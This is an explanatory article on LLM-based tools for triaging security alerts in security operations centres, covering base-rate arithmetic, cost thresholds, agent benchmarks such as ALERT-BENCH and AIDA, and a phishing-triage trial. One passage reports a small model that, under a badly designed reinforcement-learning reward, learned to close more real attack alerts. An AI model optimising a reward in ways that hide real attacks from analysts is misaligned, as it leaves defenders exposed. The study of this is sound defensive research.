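# AI decision support for cyber defence under time pressure and uncertainty

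## What do cyber defenders decide, and why is it hard?

AI decision support for cyber defence is software that helps people judge whether activity on a computer network is an attack and decide how to respond. Most of these people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. A SOC may guard a single company or sell its services to many. It typically has two to ten staff, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026).

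Software has had a part in this work for decades, mainly through rules and statistical classifiers that pick out suspicious activity. The newer arrival is the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read evidence, reason in words and use tools such as log searches. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs now use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. (SANS is a security training institute. Elastic, which hosts the summary, sells software to SOCs.)

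### One login, from alert to recovery

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to a company's network at 3:10 a.m. with a payroll clerk's user name and password, from a country where the company has no staff.

So far this is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses that word for any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy. Confidentiality means keeping data secret, integrity means keeping data unaltered, and availability means keeping services running. These three standard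 aims of security can conflict.

A record of the login reaches the SIEM (security information and event management) system, where the SOC collects and searches its logs. A rule there matches the unusual hour and country and raises an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack. An analyst must then triage the alert, which means either closing it or escalating it for deeper investigation. In many SOCs, junior "tier-1" analysts triage alerts and more senior analysts handle the escalated ones.

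*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information an analyst might look at into four kinds, in the order the analyst should ideally check them. For the payroll login, the analyst would check roughly whether the rule behind the alert matters for this customer and system, whether other alerts have gone off around the same account, what the account has done since it signed in, and whether there is evidence of the attack itself, such as a bad reputation for the address the login came from.

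Investigations are messier in practice. The researchers listened to five junior analysts think aloud through 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. The analysts gathered context about the internal machine in 97% of cases, but looked at surrounding alerts in 48% and at evidence of the attack itself in 58%. Each analyst worked through the material differently, and one went back and forth between logs and reputation checks eight times in one investigation. All five were interns with about three months' experience, and the researchers planted the attacks because real ones were too rare, so the percentages may not apply to experienced staff.

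Suppose our analyst finds that the clerk is on holiday at home and that the account has just downloaded the salary file. She escalates the alert to a senior colleague, who confirms the intrusion. He begins containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, by disabling the account and isolating any computer it has accessed. The next step is eradication, which here might mean finding a second account that the intruder created. Recovery then involves issuing new credentials and checking that nobody has altered the bank details in the payroll records. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a final review, in which the team revises its response plans and playbooks (the written or automated procedures for handling a given kind of alert).

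### Three different decisions

Whether an alert is an attack is mostly a question of fact, but the answer also depends on what counts as an attack. If the payroll clerk had simply been travelling, the rule would have correctly flagged an unusual login, but nothing would have been wrong. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic call this a benign trigger in *99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study, and found that practitioners attributed most of their "false positives" to such cases. A better detection rule can't remove them all, because the clerk's travel plans aren't in the network traffic. Failed attacks are also hard to classify. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells its analysts to dismiss them, although someone hostile did try to get in.

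To decide what to do, defenders need to know the facts and judge what matters. For example, disabling the payroll account protects the salary data, but on payday it may also stop people from being paid.

"Who may authorise it?" is a question about the organisation, and it can delay a response even after everyone has agreed on the answers to the other two. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, described such a case in September 2025. A large federal agency had found intruders in its network in the summer of 2024, contained them with its own tools, and asked CISA to check whether any remained. The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. The agency could not give CISA remote access to its SIEM, and a change control board had to approve the installation of CISA's monitoring software.

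### Too many alerts, too little evidence

Estimates of a SOC's workload vary widely, partly because people count alerts at different points. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM adoption, finds no standard benchmark. It cites reports of a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, and another source that puts the median organisation at about 100 and the largest environments near 1,000.

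The most detailed alert count from outside the security vendors is older. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues, mostly academics but including one from IBM, analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of a US supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020 the centre's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic blocker dealt with 44.9% of them, which left 13,764 a day, too many for the SOC's nine people to investigate one by one. About 0.01% of the alerts came from attacks that succeeded. The count covers one unusually open research network and leaves out alerts from individual computers, so it is a lower bound for that SOC and a poor guide to an ordinary company.

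In one intrusion from the same records, an attacker connected at 03:42 on 10 November 2021 to a database server on which one user name had no password. Two minutes later the attacker had put three files on the server and was using it to scan machines elsewhere. The first alert appeared only then, and about a thousand more followed. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. Yang and colleagues point out that because the break-in itself had raised no alerts, an attacker who lay low afterwards could have been difficult to detect. The network alerts could not reveal four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

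Intruders also try to make their activity look ordinary. At the federal agency, they used administrative tools already on the machines and created accounts that were later deleted. On 15 July 2024, four days after they got in, the agency's endpoint software (which watches individual computers) raised an alert about one of their tools, but nobody noticed it. Another server they used had no endpoint software. Delay matters because intruders can spread in the meantime, and these had reached four servers by the time new alerts caught the SOC's attention on 31 July.

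Analysts can also miss evidence that is available to them. In April 2025 Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve full-time analysts at one European SOC six real cases from their own systems and thirty minutes to judge all six, without AI. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but three of the twelve dismissed a genuine case in which an infected computer had tried to contact its controller and a defence had blocked the connection. Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they hadn't found it in the average of five minutes they had for each case.

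Even the researchers' reference answers are debatable. In their list of cases, the researchers classify a burst of Windows connectivity checks as a trivial false alarm, but in a footnote they classify it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic.

### What the written guidance leaves out

One might hope that professional standards settle how to reason through all this. Spring and Illari (2018), in *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, went looking. From roughly 350 documents they kept 29 that bear on how an investigator collects evidence, analyses it and reports it: international standards, guides from NIST, methods from the US intelligence community, and the texts that these cite. (University College London scholarships supported Spring.)

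Spring and Illari found plenty of advice on how to carry out particular tasks, but very little on which task to choose when time is short, when a few pieces of evidence justify a broader claim, or what to report so that others believe it. In the payroll case, defenders would have little help deciding whether to check the clerk's travel or the clerk's laptop first, or whether one stolen password implies that the intruder holds others. NIST's 2012 guide called prioritisation "perhaps the most critical decision point" in handling incidents but gave it about two pages, and Spring and Illari note that almost no other document gave it any space.

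They also distinguish three goals an investigator might have. Someone who wants to fix the system needs to know everything the intruder touched, but relatively little about who the intruder is. Someone who wants an arrest needs an identity and evidence that a court will admit. Someone gathering intelligence on the intruder's next move doesn't need a full list of compromised machines, and might even prefer to leave the stolen account open and watch it. So two competent people can look at the same login and want different next steps. One of the international standards in the review switches between fixing systems and preparing legal evidence without explanation.

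The review covers only written documents, up to mid-2017. Spring and Illari think it likely that small groups of analysts have good norms for these judgements and pass them on by apprenticeship. Written guidance has hardly come closer to setting out those norms since then, at least at NIST. Nelson and colleagues, whose text replaced the 2012 guide, say that the details of incident response now change too often and vary too much for a single static publication. Anyone building a tool to prioritise as a good analyst does can't simply copy the method from a standard.

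### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect logs and a settled method, because attacks are rare among alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks, and uses a tool that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts. The tool escalates 9 attacks and misses one, but it also escalates about 200 harmless alerts. A human investigator therefore receives about 209 alerts, of which 9, or about 4%, are attacks.

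Most escalations are false alarms because harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so 2% of the harmless alerts is far more than 90% of the attacks. This surprises people, since a tool with a 90% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate sounds good. The rarer the attacks, the smaller the share of escalations that are real. With one attack in 10,000 alerts, which is closer to the rate at the supercomputing centre, fewer than one escalation in 200 would be real.

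Overall accuracy is a particularly bad guide here. The tool above is right about 98% of the time, but a tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no attacks. In *Cyber Situation Awareness with Active Learning for Intrusion Detection* (McElwee and Cannady, 2019), a pre-LLM classifier tested on a public dataset had an average accuracy of 97.5% in one configuration but found 34.1% of the attacks.

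Alerts from one attack arrive in bursts, which the simplified example leaves out. The database intrusion of November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts. Yang and colleagues tie only 1,114 alerts to successful attacks in the whole later period, so nearly all of those 1,114 probably came from that one intrusion. A tool could catch almost every attack-related alert in such a record and still miss most of the attacks.

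### When is an alert worth escalating?

Whether 4% is a bad result depends on how much harm the mistakes cause. A false alarm (harmless activity judged to be an attack) wastes an investigator's time. A missed attack may do far more harm, so *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision.

Write p for the probability that an alert is an attack, C_false for the cost of escalating a harmless alert, and C_miss for the cost of closing a real one. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the alert is harmless. Closing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

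p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and rearranging gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a needless investigation costs $50 and a missed attack costs $50,000, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%, chance of an attack. An analyst should therefore escalate even an alert that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. About 4% of the alerts the tool flags are attacks, which is roughly forty times the threshold. Among the alerts it leaves unflagged, about one in 9,800 is an attack, which is well below the threshold. The costs for the 10,000 alerts in the example are as follows.

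| Rule | False escalations | Missed attacks | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 9,990 | 0 | $499,500 |
| Close everything | 0 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Follow the tool | about 200 | 1 | about $60,000 |

So a tool whose escalations are wrong 96% of the time can still be well worth having.

The derivation assumes that escalating a real attack prevents the damage and that someone is always free to investigate. The second assumption is weaker. If each escalation takes twenty minutes, 209 of them fill almost nine eight-hour shifts, and once the queue is full, the cost of a false alarm includes the damage from any real attack waiting behind it. If that brings the cost to $500 per false alarm, the threshold rises to about 1%. The rule also needs a credible estimate of p. The decision here depends on telling 0.05% from 0.2%, and I doubt anyone can do that by intuition.

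The same formula shows how experts can agree about the evidence but disagree about the response. Suppose the payroll login has a 4% chance of being an attack, and two experts must decide whether to disable the account now. The first thinks a wrongful shutdown would cost $500, which puts her threshold at about 1%, so she disables the account. The second runs the payroll service and knows the effects of a missed payday. He estimates the cost at $5,000, which puts his threshold at about 9%, so he waits and investigates further. She has given more weight to confidentiality and he to availability, so more log data might not resolve their disagreement unless it changed the probability substantially. Such differences are familiar in SOCs, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, notes documented disagreement between analysts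 and managers over priorities. Choosing whose cost estimate a tool should use is a separate problem from whether the tool can calculate the threshold.

### Advice, approval and acting alone

A tool can have very different amounts of authority in this process. It may only give advice, in which case it reports that the payroll login looks like someone using a stolen password and recommends disabling the account, and a person decides and acts. It may prepare to disable the account and do so once a person approves. Or it may disable the account at 03:11 without approval, and the analyst finds out at eight in the morning.

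Automated defences were acting without human approval before LLMs. The blocker at the supercomputing centre has cut off suspicious addresses in real time since 2020, and it handled about 6.5 million alerts in the later period of the study. Its designers meant it to act only on patterns that strongly indicate an attack, but by Yang and colleagues' figures, roughly two in five of the alerts it handled came from benign activity, such as scans by outside security firms. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocker without documenting it.

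A SOC can let software block scanners without an analyst's approval, largely because blocking a friendly one by mistake does little harm. Disabling the payroll account on payday could do much more harm, so the case for automating it is weaker even when the software reports the same confidence.

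## How does an AI tool investigate an alert?

Older detection tools raise alerts but leave the investigation to people. Some use fixed rules, like the one that flagged the payroll login. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for each account or machine and scores how far new activity departs from it. Later systems add up weak signals about the same person or device and raise an alert when the total is high enough.

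*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared these techniques on a simulated company network with planted attacks. Fixed rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Learned baselines found 56% with 317 false alarms a day. A method that added up signals for each account or device, and discounted frequent ones, found 62% with 30 false alarms a day.

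All these tools follow a procedure that someone fixed in advance. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tools don't decide what else to look for when the evidence leaves the question open. An LLM agent can make that decision. Given the payroll login, it could look up what the account did next and use the answer to choose another search.

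Security vendors took up the idea quickly. In 2025 Google Cloud announced an agent that investigates each alert, gives a verdict and logs its evidence and reasoning. By June 2026 it had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, but Google's announcement gave no false alarm rate. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* covers a limited set of alert types. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, October 2025) splits the job between several LLM agents, some of which gather evidence while another weighs it and decides. Several of the researchers work for a vendor, Fluency Security.

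### One investigation, step by step

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a simple AI tool that investigates alerts in steps that are easy to follow. They work at the University of Oslo and Norway's defence research establishment, and the European Union paid for the study.

The test alert concerns a web server and reads only "Suspicious behaviour". A standard query first counts the events on that server in the surrounding half hour and lists the most common warnings and addresses. The LLM receives the alert and this overview, then plans its searches. It can choose up to four ready-made queries, such as which addresses set off the most warnings or which web pages they requested. It can also write one query of its own, and it must choose keywords to look for in the plain-text logs.

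Ordinary software runs the searches after checking that they only read data and stay within the half hour. In the researchers' example, the results include 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, all from the address 127.0.0.1, and many malformed web requests.

A second call to the same LLM condenses the results into a summary. A third call receives only the summary, so anything the summary leaves out can't affect the verdict, which is malicious, benign or uncertain. The third call can also send the case back once for more searches. In the example the verdict was malicious, with a stated confidence of 0.9 and a recommendation to reset daryl's password. The LLM hadn't found the intruder, though, because 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses to refer to itself. An analyst would still need to work out where the attempts came from.

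The searches made a large difference when Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small models 100 times each on logs from an attack. No run ended in a malicious verdict when the models had only the alert and the overview, but 81% to 100% did with the searches, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini was right every time with the searches. On logs from a quiet period, only 2 of 400 runs ended in a malicious verdict, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 of its runs, so it would not have saved an analyst any work.

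This was a single attack. The LLM's instructions listed repeated login failures among the things to look for, which is a big hint when the attacker is guessing passwords.

Commercial agents work in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent waits five minutes by default for related events to arrive, then takes about 60 seconds on average to investigate. It checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and uses what it finds to plan further searches. The analyst gets a verdict, a confidence level and a timeline of the steps. If the first look suggests that an alert is low risk, the agent stops there, so it investigates these alerts the least.

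### When the agent has to find the evidence

Many tests of LLMs in security don't examine whether the model can decide what to search for. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested eleven LLMs on 135 alerts but supplied the relevant evidence with each one. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) did make agents search 57 tables of logs, but to answer set questions about attacks rather than to decide whether an alert deserves a person's attention.

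ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues presented in October 2026, is closer to the real job. Three of the four researchers are at US universities and one is at Google. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack campaign, through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 harmless. The agent starts with one alert. It can search for related alerts, follow a user or an address, count activity and look for unusual patterns. It must then escalate the alert or close it.

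The researchers compared five common ways of organising an LLM's reasoning. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with the same search tools.

| Method | How it works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 3 × 5 | 54.2% |
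| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 70.2% |

(The percentages for ReAct and Self-Refine are our calculation from the paper's totals.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed far more alerts. Yet the same model and tools could catch most of the missed alerts, because 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, though only 32 were escalated by all five.

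GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Jajodia and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet significantly outperformed earlier models at analysing incidents, so a current model might miss less than GPT-4.1 did. How the methods failed is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

The agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found at least one. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 mistaken closures came from investigations that had found no records.

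An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. In the payroll case, a search for other sign-ins from the same foreign address might find nothing because the intruder used that address only once, so the empty result would be no reason to think the clerk had signed in.

Searching for longer didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. This may be partly because some attacks leave few traces and also look harmless. But on the 120 attack alerts where both tools found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records more often. The habit of closing alerts when searches find nothing is also easy to miss in overall accuracy, because investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures of harmless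 alerts.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly shifted verdicts towards "attack", and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification shifted them the other way, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. For 74 of the 95 verdicts it changed, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record and had only reread the same material and its own earlier reasoning.

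With all five methods, the agents also required no stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Nobody may look at a closed alert again, so an agent should search harder before closing one. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and agents using four of the methods found less before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating. This failure overlaps with the first, since an agent that gives up after empty searches will also have little evidence when it closes the alert.

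### AIDA's four roles and its ledger

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to prevent these failures. It divides an investigation between four components:

- The Strategist, an LLM, chooses the searches and then commits itself to a proposed verdict, citing the evidence for it.
- The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches. It records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run.
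- The Adversary, an LLM, looks for evidence against the proposed verdict, or for missing evidence that could change it. It can't see the Strategist's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.
- The Judge, also an LLM, decides. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one it needs either a positive innocent explanation or a thorough enough search. If important evidence is missing it can order another round, up to a total of three.

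All four work from a ledger that records the alert, the evidence, the proposed verdict, the challenge and the decision. They can add entries but never overwrite them, so an analyst could later retrace the investigation.

In one case, the user rebecca.blake logged in to her email seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed that this was an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person typing. The Adversary objected that all seven had succeeded, that they came from one address inside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

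On the 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 40.4% for Direct-Prompt. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the five simpler methods escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. That rate fits the sample, in which 18.0% of alerts came from the attack, and only 12 of AIDA's roughly 230 escalations were false alarms. AIDA searched about twice as much before closing an alert as before escalating one.

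AIDA investigated each alert in 12.7 seconds, at a cost of about $0.11. We calculated the results for a SOC with 10,000 alerts, 10 of them attacks, assuming the same error rates. AIDA would cost about $1,090 and send analysts about 117 harmless alerts along with nearly all the attacks.

### Which part of AIDA does the work?

To find out, the researchers removed roles one at a time and retested on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. They scored each version by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with every missed attack alert and every false alarm:

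F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

Without the Judge, the Adversary made the final decision. False alarms rose from one to nine and F1 fell from 0.952 to 0.895, while the number of attack alerts caught rose from 50 to 51. So the Judge's measurable contribution is to prevent false alarms. The full test supports this. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, and it caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed.

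The Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54, the same number as the complete system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Its F1 was 0.917, and the difference from full AIDA was too small to be statistically clear. Removing only the Adversary also made no statistically clear difference. The option of ordering another round did not affect the main result, because every investigation with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round.

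Most of the improvement on missed attacks therefore seems to come from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions may matter a great deal. In them, the researchers explain that closing an alert about a real attack is far worse than escalating a harmless one, that an empty search doesn't prove safety, and that for scanning attacks the alert itself may hold the only evidence. They adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. Giving ReAct the same instructions would help test how much the division into roles adds.

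Results also depend on the model. On the 300 alerts, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098.

### Two rules that beat the benchmark

Two detection rules produced 220 of the benchmark's 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, which casts doubt on what the benchmark measures. One rule, which fires when a web server returns an error for a bad request, produced 187 of the attack alerts. The other, which fires on repeated errors of this kind from the same source, produced 33.

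Suppose a SOC escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else unread. It would catch 220 attack alerts, miss 5 and raise no false alarms. By our calculation:

Two rules: F1 = 440 / (440 + 0 + 5) = 0.989

AIDA: F1 = 436 / (436 + 12 + 7) = 0.958

A filter with no LLM and no searches would have beaten AIDA.

These results don't justify using such a filter in a SOC. We chose the two rules after seeing the answers, and ordinary broken links and faulty programs on a busy public website could trigger them all day. But an agent can score well on this sample by recognising that web errors are suspicious, without investigating much. The other five attack alerts are a better test of investigation, and AIDA missed four of them: all three from a scan for running services and one of the two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate.

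The shortcut makes the five simpler methods look worse, because GPT-4.1 was given the same alerts with the same clue and still closed at least 40% of those from the attack.

AIDA's 3.1% miss rate is also imprecise. It is based on seven misses in 225 alerts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6.3% if the alerts are independent. But all 225 alerts come from one campaign, and 220 of them from two kinds of web scanning, so the uncertainty is larger for a different attack.

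Tsegai and colleagues did test AIDA on a different attack, involving password cracking and data theft, from the same family of datasets. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 24%. In the one miss, a familiar kind of failure, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a longer scan, found nothing but the original alert, and proposed closing it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed because they had the same incomplete evidence.

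### Missed alerts and missed attacks

All these figures count alerts, but a SOC needs to know how many attacks it would miss. Even Chain-of-Verification, the weakest method, escalated 67 alerts from the campaign. An analyst who followed up on any one of them might have uncovered the rest.

Canale, who lists only a personal website as an affiliation, counted both in November 2026. The simulated network has 200 employees and is modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. A detection system combines weak signals into alerts. An LLM then reads each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's job and usual hours. The alert closes if the LLM judges it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

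Filtering alerts with an LLM cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to 3.3 with Gemini 4 and 2.7 with the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. But of 59 alerts that showed the model part of an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and flash-lite closed 31. As a result, of the 39 attacks the detection system had found, 12 had no alert left in the analysts' queue with Gemini 4, and 17 had none with flash-lite.

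Empty searches can't explain these mistakes, because the LLM was given the evidence without having to search for it. When Canale let Gemini 4 search for itself, it missed somewhat fewer attacks, 9 of the 39, but let through 9.3 false alarms a day. Canale's instructions may partly explain the mistakes. They included a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples such as nightly backups and travel, whereas AIDA's included a warning about the consequences of closing an attack. The two studies also used different models and alerts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the wording matters.

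An experiment in training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, shows how easily a tool can learn the wrong threshold for closing alerts. Canale trained the model first on labelled examples, then by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each answer and adjusts to increase it. Closing an alert scored 1 point if it was harmless and −1 if it was an attack. Sending an alert to a person scored 0 if it was harmless and 0.5 if it was an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it to a person. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4.

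With the costs of $50 and $50,000 used earlier, closing an alert was cheaper only if the chance of an attack was below about 0.1%. But the reward favoured closing an alert even when that chance was one in three. Before the reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen in training. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but couldn't prove it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger had mixed results.

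A more reliable remedy was to limit what the LLM could close. In the complete system that Canale recommends, rare and severe signals and all alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts. The LLM may close other alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. Better detection also raises several alerts for most attacks, so a single mistake is less likely to hide an attack. Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those depended on the LLM's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods that Canale generated after settling the design, it missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

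## Do analysts decide faster and better with AI?

The tests described so far scored AI tools working alone. In most SOCs, an analyst reads the tool's output and then decides. An accurate tool may not help if the analyst ignores it, repeats all its work or follows it into a mistake. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't. The cleanest comparison is a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that nothing else should differ systematically between the groups.

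### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft has built an agent that judges each reported email and gives its reasons. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measures how much the agent helps analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which ran the trial. The paper doesn't name the LLM behind the agent.

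The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, about a quarter of them with less than a year's experience. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, working from screenshots, message text and defused attachments. Anyone who made an honest effort earned $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. There were three groups:

- The Control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
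- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it had flagged as malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

Bono reports that the Aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group, and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate, as measured by F1. Bono calculated both figures by assuming that the Aware group read only the emails the agent flagged, as analysts do in the actual product, where the agent closes the emails it judges harmless. In the trial, the group read all 25 emails so that Bono could see how they reacted to each kind of verdict.

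When both groups read everything, the agent saved little time. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes and the Control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper labels its times as seconds per email, but they add up only if these two are minutes for the whole queue.)

### Where "6.5 times" comes from

Suppose a share p of reported emails is malicious, and the agent's precision, the share of its flagged emails that is malicious, is π. An analyst who reads only flagged emails then finds malicious ones π / p times as fast as an analyst who reads every reported email, if both read at the same speed and recognise the same share of the malicious emails they read.

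In Microsoft's sample 11 of 93 emails were malicious, so p was 11.8%, and the agent happened to judge all 93 correctly, so π was 1. The filter alone would then make analysts 1 / 0.118, or about 8.5, times as productive. The same calculation for Bono's other scenarios gives the middle column here:

| Assumptions | Filter alone | Estimate from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% malicious, agent always right | 8.5 | 6.5 |
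| 11.8% malicious, 80% of flags right | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 20% malicious, agent always right | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% malicious, 80% of flags right | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The trial's estimates are lower than the filter alone would give, mainly because the Aware analysts spent longer on each flagged email. So the speed-up comes from having less to read. Bono reaches a similar conclusion from the Blind group's results, attributing 83% of the gain to the filter and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The rows with an 80% agent are more realistic, since Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples were close to that figure.

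Malicious emails found per minute is an odd measure of success because it ignores the malicious emails the agent misses. If the agent flagged half as many malicious emails with the same precision, its score wouldn't change. Recall, the share of all malicious emails that get caught, has to be checked separately. The Control group's recall was 79%. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and closes the rest, the Aware group's would have been 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But the trial was meant to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of the manual level, and this estimate can't establish that it would.

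The 77% improvement in accuracy also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.93 with that agent, but only to 0.77 with one that has 80% precision and 80% recall. The second agent alone has an F1 of 0.80, so human review made the result slightly worse. Of every 100 emails it flags, 80 are malicious and 20 are harmless. At the trial's rates, reviewers would correctly dismiss about 9 of the harmless emails but wrongly dismiss about 10 of the malicious ones, which is a bad result if a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

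### When the agent was wrong

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing the verdict and attaching a plausible explanation. Each queue contained one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless. The table compares how often the Aware group agreed with each kind of verdict and how often the Control group gave the same answer without seeing the verdict.

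| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict from the AI nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, against available evidence. The evidence was available, since 83% of the Control group caught the same kind of email.

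The analysts had some reason to agree with the agent, though. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. They scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so answering "malicious" gave a higher expected score only if the chance that the email was malicious was above 1 in 5. After a "not malicious" verdict, that chance was about 1 in 20 before they had opened the email.

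A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts don't accept these verdicts without checking them. The evidence is limited because each analyst saw only one such email. A rough 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from −13 to +25 points, so the effect could still be sizeable.

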